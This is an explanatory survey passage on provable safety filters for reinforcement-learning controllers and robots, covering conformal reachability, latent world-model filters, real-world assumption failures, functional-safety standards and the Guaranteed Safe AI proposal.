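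The ReCORS algorithm trains a policy to remain verifiably safe for gradually longer periods. It was compared with five other algorithms on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, keeping a car in its lane, three drone tasks, and two tasks from Safety Gymnasium. On the pole task, ReCORS guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, whereas no other algorithm had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In longer runs without a guarantee, ReCORS had very few safety violations.

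Two of the other algorithms, RESPO and CRPO, had comparable guarantees on drone tasks, but only because the drone learned to stay roughly in place. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, two algorithms earned more reward than ReCORS but had weaker safety guarantees. The largest task had 72 observed variables. ReCORS assumes that the policy observes the whole state, which is rarely true of real robots.

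### Invariant sets with a probability

Conformal reachability certifies runs of a fixed length from random starting states. A filter needs a set of states from which it can keep the machine safe. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate such a set C from recorded transitions. With confidence at least η in the data,

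for every s in C, some policy gives P(s₀, …, s_N are all in C) ≥ 1 − ε.

After N steps the system is still in C with probability at least 1 − ε, so the policy can start again. Over k such periods, the probability of staying safe is at least (1 − ε)ᵏ, a bound that tends to zero as k grows.

The guarantee assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which the probability of reaching any set of states is a weighted sum of known functions of the current state and action, with unknown weights. The algorithm estimates the chance of staying in C by least squares and subtracts a margin for statistical error. It needs fresh data to certify the set, because a set chosen to look safe on one dataset may look safe partly by luck.

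The test was MountainCar, a task with two state variables and three actions in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With the filter, all 30 training runs of each learning algorithm, DQN and SARSA, were free of violations, compared with 9 of 30 without it. DQN reached the goal in 28 runs with the filter, up from 23, while SARSA reached it in 20, down from 23.

The theorem does not cover this test. It requires smooth functions, which means the probability of landing in a given region must change gradually with the starting state. In MountainCar, which is deterministic, this probability jumps from 0 to 1. The safe runs are therefore evidence that the filter can work when this assumption is false.

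### Safety filters inside a learned simulator

Some failures are hard to define with state variables. A robot that slides a fried egg onto a plate must not flip it, but nobody has a practical formula for the egg's position and shape. A person can instead label which of the robot's camera images show a failure.

A latent world model is a simulator learned from such images. An encoder network compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and a second network predicts the next latent state from z and the action. A third network learns from the labels to compute a safety margin ℓ(z). An engineer can then use the discounted safety equation to train a safety value function V by reinforcement learning on runs that the world model generates. On the robot, the filter passes an action if V is above a threshold at the predicted next latent state. Otherwise it switches to the safety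 policy learned along with V.

Any error in the predicted dynamics carries over to this filter, because V measures safety under those dynamics. If the world model was trained only on data from dry roads, V is too high on a wet road, where the car needs more distance to stop. More training inside the world model brings V closer to the value function for the wrong dynamics. The error is also hard to detect by testing V inside the world model, because V is consistent with the model's predictions.

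### Adjusting the filter to observed errors

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, detect such flaws by comparing predictions with what happens. At each step, their filter measures the distance eₜ between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder computes from the new image. From recent distances, it sets a radius qₜ₊₁ for the next prediction, and it judges the action by the lowest value of V within that radius. If too many errors exceed the radius, the rule

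αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

makes it larger. Here errₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, α is the target share of such errors, and the radius is based on the (1 − αₜ) quantile of past errors. An upper limit q_max, calibrated on recorded runs, keeps the search near the prediction. The filter starts with the radius at this limit, so it is most cautious when it has no data.

In one simulation, a car trained on normal ground entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast. Three other latent filters let it hit an obstacle. UNISafe measures disagreement among several prediction networks, but their predictions were all wrong in the same way. ACoFi checks whether the value function is consistent with its training target, which it was because both came from the same wrong model. The new filter's prediction error rose sharply in the slippery zone, and it steered the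 car away in time.

Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real Franka robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They trained the world model on 350 successful and 150 failed attempts, then replayed recorded actions with each filter, for a total of 480 runs. When camera images reached the filters ten steps late, about two-thirds of a second, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the others. Its extra search raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 ms per step, which is still fast enough for the robot to make 15 decisions a second.

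UNISafe had the fewest failures in one set of tests, in which a simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase while the researchers altered the timing of the predictions or the images. But UNISafe often stalled before finishing, and the new filter completed more of these episodes than any other method.

The theorem behind the filter guarantees much less than the experiments show. It limits the share of steps at which the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real arm, this share is at most 45% plus 17/T in a run of T steps, or 62% for 100 steps, with probability at least 75%. According to the paper, the method gives no formal safety guarantee, and recovery actions missing from the calibration runs can violate exchangeability.

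The filter also has to observe an error before it can respond to it. While a car only cruises on a wet road, the filter observes no errors in predicted braking. If the car first brakes 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the error appears too late for it to stop.

### Training against plausible errors

A filter can avoid this delay if its training allows for errors. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) trains the safety value function against an opponent that changes the world model's predictions. This is the game from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, played in the latent space. The disturbance set D is hard to choose because a bound on the numbers in z has no clear physical meaning.

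In their method, LUCID, the world model predicts a probability distribution over next latent states. The opponent may replace this distribution with any other within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A second constraint excludes latent states unlike any in the training data, since the opponent could otherwise choose states that correspond to no real scene. Conformal prediction sets both limits from recorded runs.

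A simulated car with known dynamics allowed an exact check of the learned safe sets. When disturbances could push the car off course, an ordinary latent filter labelled 34% of unsafe states safe, compared with 6.6% for LUCID. Halving the calibrated divergence limit raised LUCID's error rate on unsafe states to 27%. Doubling the limit made LUCID reject 73% of safe states, and removing the second constraint made it reject 76%.

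Another experiment used a simulated arm that tilts one block to slide another onto a third, with random mass, friction and bounciness. The table shows how often each task failed.

| Task | No filter | Ordinary latent filter | LUCID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, steering randomly reversed | – | 11.4% | 3.8% |
| Car, pushed off course | – | 21.8% | 2.1% |
| Blocks, policy trained by reinforcement learning | 54% | 54% | 19% |
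| Blocks, policy trained by imitation | 42% | 40% | 24% |

The ordinary filter hardly helped with the blocks, because its value function averages over the predicted outcomes and the failures came from unlucky outcomes. LUCID also raised the success rate, from 44% to 73% for the first policy and from 55% to 63% for the second. On a real robot arm serving the fried egg from spatulas with different surfaces, LUCID cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

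With a chosen probability, all transitions in a new run lie within the calibrated divergence limit, but only if the run is exchangeable with the recorded ones. A spatula much more slippery than any in the data is therefore not covered. The calibration applies to the predictions, but the value function and the opponent are also trained networks, and they may be wrong even within the limit. The table still includes failures, so the method does not provide a hard guarantee.

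### A humanoid with a camera and LiDAR

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) applies a latent filter to a Unitree G1 humanoid that has to walk around bins. An existing walking policy controls the joints, and the filter changes only the commanded forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The filter's latent state comes from a camera, LiDAR (which measures distances with laser pulses), or both.

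This design does not require a world model, because the safety value function can learn from transitions in a physics simulator, with images rendered from a 3D reconstruction of the real laboratory. The filter is then subject to the simulator's errors instead of a learned model's. In randomised simulations with up to two bins, the filter with both sensors had the highest success rate and the fewest collisions, and kept the robot furthest from the bins. For the real robot, Li fine-tuned the filters on recordings of physical demonstrations. The thesis measures how much the filter reduces collisions but does not prove a bound on them.

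### The methods compared

The methods in the table with the strongest guarantees have been tested only in simulation, while those that have run on real robots using camera images have no proven bound on failure.

| Method | Main assumption | Data | Guarantee | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process shielding (Goodall) | valid confidence band, nearly normal predictions, proved backup policy | transitions collected during training | bounded failure probability per episode, if the band is valid | simulated Hopper, 11 observed variables, backup always in control |
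| Conformal reachability (Ma and colleagues) | exchangeable runs, fully observed state | 1,000 calibration runs, 2,000 starting states | bounded failure probability over K steps from a random start | simulated car, 72 observed variables |
| Probabilistic invariant set (Hashimoto and colleagues) | transition probabilities linear in known functions | separate data for building and certifying the set | stays in the set for N steps with probability 1 − ε, at confidence η | simulated MountainCar, 2 state variables |
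| Error-adjusted latent filter (Cao and Bansal) | exchangeable runs | 500 labelled attempts, 30 calibration runs | limit on how often errors exceed the radius | real arm with three camera views |
| LUCID (Seo and Bajcsy) | exchangeable runs | for the blocks, about 3,000 training and 200 calibration runs | predictions within the limit with a chosen probability | real arm with two cameras |
| Humanoid filter (Li) | accurate simulator and networks | simulated transitions, real demonstrations | none | real humanoid with camera and LiDAR |

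## Assumptions that fail on real machines and in open environments

Even if the equations of the braking car are exactly right, the brakes always deliver 5 m/s², and there are no disturbances, the car can still hit the wall. This is because the proof also assumes that each action takes effect immediately, that the filter has the true state, and that nothing else on the road moves.

### Delay

Sensor data take time to process, and a command takes time to reach the brakes. If the total delay is 0.2 seconds, a car at 10 m/s travels 2 m before it starts to slow down. A filter that ignores the delay commands braking only when the car is 10 m from the wall. The car has 8 m left when the brakes engage and hits the wall at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 8) ≈ 4.5 m/s. Brakes a fifth weaker than the model assumes would have the same effect.

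Adding 2 m to the stopping distance is enough only if the car holds its speed during the delay. If the last command was to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car covers 2.04 m during the delay and reaches 10.4 m/s. It then needs another 10.82 m to stop, for a total of 12.86 m. With the delay, what happens next depends on distance, speed and the commands the car has yet to carry out.

A safety filter can account for a delay by adding the commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect to the state. For a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds, a delay of 0.2 seconds means storing two past commands. The filter uses them to predict the state at the moment its new action will take effect, and checks the action from that predicted state. This adds very little computation to a backup-based filter, since it simulates the future anyway, but it adds two dimensions to a Hamilton–Jacobi grid.

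If the delay varies, the filter has to be safe for every delay up to some limit, and someone has to show that the delay never exceeds that limit. If the computer occasionally pauses for half a second, a machine moving at 10 m/s travels 5 m during the pause before the filter can respond.

### State estimation

A filter has only an estimate of the state. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the whole state can be measured with bounded precision. Suppose the car's distance reading can be off by up to 0.5 m and its speed reading by up to 0.3 m/s. When the speed reading is 10 m/s, the true speed may be 10.3 m/s, and the car would then need 10.3²/10 = 10.6 m to stop. The wall may also be 0.5 m closer than measured, so the filter must require a measured distance of 11.1 m instead of 10 m.

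In general, the action has to be safe from every state that fits the measurements, just as it has to be safe for every disturbance. The car always has such an action, because full braking is the best response from every state. A drone that cannot tell which side of a post it is nearer to may have no such action unless it slows down earlier.

Real sensor errors may have no firm bound. If they follow a normal distribution, about one reading in 370 is off by more than three standard deviations. At ten independent readings a second, that happens about every 37 seconds. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that engineers often infer the safe set itself from noisy measurements, so its boundary usually holds only with some probability.

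A bound on the distance error also doesn't help if the sensor misses the wall. On a bend, the filter can treat the edge of the visible area as a wall. With 15 m of visible road, the car may then drive at no more than √150 ≈ 12.2 m/s. This limit protects it from a parked truck round the corner, but not from an oncoming one.

### The time between checks

For the car and the wall, checking the end of each step also covers the rest of the step, but this is not true of most systems. A drone that flies at 10 m/s and checks its predicted position every 0.2 seconds travels 2 m between checks, so the checks could miss a thin post in its path.

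A speed limit bounds how far the drone can travel between checks. With a limit of 10 m/s, the drone is never more than 0.1 seconds, or 1 m, from a position that the filter has checked. If every checked position is more than 1 m from the nearest obstacle, the drone cannot hit anything between checks. Checking ten times as often reduces the required margin to 10 cm but takes ten times as much computation.

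### A simplified model of a quadruped

Safety filters for legged robots often rely on models that leave out most of the robot. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a policy to steer a four-legged Unitree Go2 around obstacles while an existing controller moved the legs. Their filter's model has six variables: two position coordinates, the heading, and the commanded forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The backup policy is to stop, which the model represents as each command shrinking towards zero in proportion to e^(−8t).

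The robot's LiDAR measures distances in 120 directions. The filter predicts the stopping manoeuvre at 20 moments over four seconds and compares each predicted position with every point in the scan, which gives 2,400 conditions. It combines these and several hundred others, such as limits on the commands, with a smooth minimum,

softmin(c₁, …, c_M) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κc₁) + … + e^(−κc_M)),

where κ sets how closely it follows the true minimum. Its value is never above the smallest of the cᵢ, so if it is non-negative, every condition holds. The filter then has to enforce only one barrier condition, and a short formula gives the smallest correction. A decision took 2.5 ms, compared with 30.5 ms for a quadratic program with all the conditions kept separate.

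The theorem guarantees that the modelled robot stays clear of the scanned obstacles if the filter acts continuously, the robot starts in the safe set and the barrier condition always has a solution. Cinun and Hu state that this guarantee does not cover errors in how the full body follows the commands, geometry hidden from the sensor, moving obstacles missing from the model, or arbitrary LiDAR noise. They also exclude the time between the 20 predicted moments and between the filter's updates, which happen ten times a second.

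Some of these gaps are less serious than others. The modelled robot stops from 2 m/s within 25 cm, so it moves at most 20 cm between two predicted moments. An obstacle missed in that interval could come only a centimetre or two inside the clearance of about 24 cm that the filter keeps around the robot's body.

The stopping model is more doubtful. To follow the commands exactly, a robot would initially have to slow down at 16 m/s², or 1.6 times gravity, and feet on an ordinary floor do not have that much grip. A robot that slows at 4 m/s² needs 50 cm to stop, twice what the model predicts. The filter requires an extra 60 cm of clearance at the end of the predicted stop to allow for such errors, but the theorem does not show that this is always enough.

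In simulation, the filtered policy failed in 0.3% of episodes on the maps used for training. On three new maps with increasingly different obstacles, it failed in 1.2%, 11.4% and 38.6% of episodes. Failure meant hitting an obstacle, falling or touching the boundary wall. Cinun and Hu also trained three variants of the policy, changing how the learning algorithm took derivatives through the filter and whether it penalised corrections. With the same filter, the four policies failed in 20.6% to 98.0% of episodes on the hardest map. The theorem applies to any policy, so if its assumptions had held and its guarantee had covered every kind of failure, none of the four would have failed.

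The method is still useful. Ordinary SAC without a filter failed in 82.6% of episodes on the hardest map. On a real Go2, SAFTER reached the goal in 22 of 30 trials on one course and 23 of 30 on another, while the best of the other methods tested reached it in 19 and 5.

An engineer could extend the proof to the full robot by bounding how far the body can stray from the simplified model and enlarging every obstacle by that distance. But proving such a bound requires a model of the full robot, which the simplified model was meant to avoid, and a bound fitted to measurements may not hold in new conditions. The six-variable model also doesn't represent whether the robot is upright, so a proof about it cannot rule out a fall.

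### Contact and friction

Slightly weaker brakes make a car's stopping distance only slightly longer, but when a robot handles objects, a 10% error in friction can make it drop one. Suppose a gripper presses on each side of a 1 kg box, which weighs 9.8 newtons, with a force of 10 newtons. Friction can support up to 2 × μ × 10 newtons, where μ is the friction coefficient. The grip can support 10 newtons if μ is 0.5, which is enough to hold the box, but only 9 newtons if μ is 0.45, so the box falls.

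A filter can require a firmer grip to cover the lowest plausible friction, but that may crush the object or overload the motors. The robot can also test the object first. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, simulated a task in which one robot arm picks up a box and hands it to another. Their method

1. simulates the plan once with the best estimates of the box's mass and friction,
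2. picks out the riskiest moments, two in this experiment,
3. recomputes each of them for a 48 × 48 grid of masses and friction coefficients,
4. scores each result from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the box is about to slip or a motor is at its limit,
5. accepts the plan if the average score at each moment, weighted by the probability of each combination, is below 0.75.

At first the uncertainty was large, with a standard deviation for the mass of more than three times the estimate. The control policy failed the check because its motor score was 0.781. Johansson and colleagues then assumed that the robot had tested the box, which gave new estimates and a much narrower range. The same policy then passed, with scores of 0.367 for the motors and 0.319 for the grip.

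Passing this check does not prove that a plan is safe. Because the score is an average, a plan could pass even if half of the likely boxes were about to slip. If those scored 1 and the rest 0.4, the average would be 0.7. The method also assumes that the riskiest moments in the first simulation, which uses a single mass and friction coefficient, are the riskiest in all the others. Johansson and colleagues say that the method gives no absolute guarantee.

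Safety is even harder to guarantee for longer tasks. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) find little formal support for safety claims about long tasks that involve a lot of contact. They note that an early mistake, such as misidentifying an object, can stay hidden until a later step depends on it.

### People and traffic

A filter can treat people as disturbances, like wind. Suppose a pedestrian can walk at up to 2 m/s in any direction, and the failure set contains every contact between car and pedestrian. Then even a parked car is unsafe, because the pedestrian can walk into it. If people could be anywhere, the maximal safe set would be empty, and the filter would have no safe action to choose.

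Engineers therefore often prove a weaker property called passive safety, which requires only that the vehicle is standing still if a collision happens. A pedestrian walking into a stationary car does not violate it. At 10 m/s, the car needs 2 seconds and 10 m to stop, and in that time a pedestrian can walk 4 m towards it, so the car must keep at least 14 m from anyone ahead who might approach.

Legal safety requires that the vehicle not cause a collision by breaking traffic rules, and it usually assumes that others follow them. Suppose one car follows another at 10 m/s, both can brake at 5 m/s², and the rear car reacts after 0.2 seconds. If the front car stops only by braking, a gap of 2 m is enough. If it hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the rear car needs 12 m. With a gap of only 2 m, the rear car hits it at 10 m/s, before it begins to brake. Whether this collision violates the guarantee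 depends on what the specification assumes about the front car.

Krasowski and colleagues explain that legal safety specifications do not count an unavoidable collision caused by someone else as a safety violation. They cite published proofs of legal safety for autonomous driving and robotics. These proofs are useful because no controller can prevent every collision that others might cause. But a car with a proof of legal safety could still crash often on a road where many drivers break the rules. Estimating how often requires data on how people drive, and the estimate may change if drivers behave differently around automated cars.

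### Hazards missing from the failure set

A filter prevents only the failures that someone has defined. Suppose the braking vehicle is a bus with standing passengers, and the failure set contains only collisions with the wall. The filter lets the bus approach the wall until it reaches the edge of the safe set, then brakes at 5 m/s². The proof that the bus will not hit the wall is correct, but braking this hard could throw passengers to the floor and injure them.

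Once someone notices the hazard, the engineer can limit the braking to, say, 2 m/s². The bus then needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. If a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, no action prevents both kinds of harm, so someone has to decide in advance which rule the filter may break.

Hess and colleagues say that a filter's guarantee depends on identifying the harmful states correctly, and that it doesn't cover requirements nobody can model or measure. They define an open environment as one containing situations that designers did not anticipate. Engineers can keep adding to the list of known hazards as they discover new ones, but this does not show that the list is complete.

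### Safety filters in functional-safety certification

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general industrial standard for it, and ISO 26262 applies to road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, for example because a system's intended functions are inadequate for a situation. Hess and colleagues examine how far a safety filter could help a manufacturer meet such standards.

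The standards require the manufacturer to show that risk is acceptably low. Hess and colleagues break the risk down into four factors:

rate of severe harm = R × P₁ × P₂ × P₃.

Here R is how often the system behaves hazardously, P₁ is the probability that this leads to a critical event, P₂ is the probability that the event then cannot be controlled, and P₃ is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. A safety filter mainly reduces P₂, and brings it to zero if the model, the disturbance bound and the measurements are all correct. Hess and colleagues call this an idealisation and say that in practice a filter can reduce P₂ but not eliminate it.

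If a vehicle behaves hazardously once every 100 hours and each of the three probabilities is 0.1, severe harm occurs once every 100,000 hours on average. If a filter's assumptions fail in 1% of critical events, and all of these go uncontrolled, adding the filter lowers the rate to once every million hours. The proof shows that the other 99% of events are harmless, but the 1% figure has to be estimated from testing or operating experience.

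Safety filters fit the safety standards well in some respects. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, recommends monitoring a learned component while it runs and switching to a backup when the component leaves its expected conditions. A safety filter does much the same by monitoring the machine's state. The standards also require a manufacturer to define the conditions in which the system may operate, such as a maximum wind speed. A disturbance bound can express such a limit mathematically, although the system still has to detect when the wind exceeds it.

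Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing, because one proof could cover a whole class of similar situations. They cite estimates that validating automated driving by testing alone would take hundreds of millions of miles. But their argument is conceptual, and they describe the actual saving as an open question for future research. Certifying the safe set could take as much work as validating the original controller, and the manufacturer would still have to identify the hazards and define the operating conditions by other means.

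### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that advanced AI in general should come with guarantees of this kind. A developer would need a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it violates it.

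Critics object that nobody has an adequate model of people and institutions. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty and represent a person by a set of possible behaviours. They add that an AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. They also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world.

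The first reply is weak because, as the pedestrian example shows, a set that contains everything people might do may leave no safe action. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, asks how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology. The last reply is fair, but it does not show that a good enough model can be built.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme to develop the approach, which Dalrymple originally led and which ends in late 2027. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved so fast that training specialised ones seemed much less valuable. The current director, Ammann, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) moving £18 million from that work to verification tools, and considers timely international agreement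 on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI less likely than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and now concentrates on cybersecurity. Proofs are easier for software because the code itself specifies most of the transition model.
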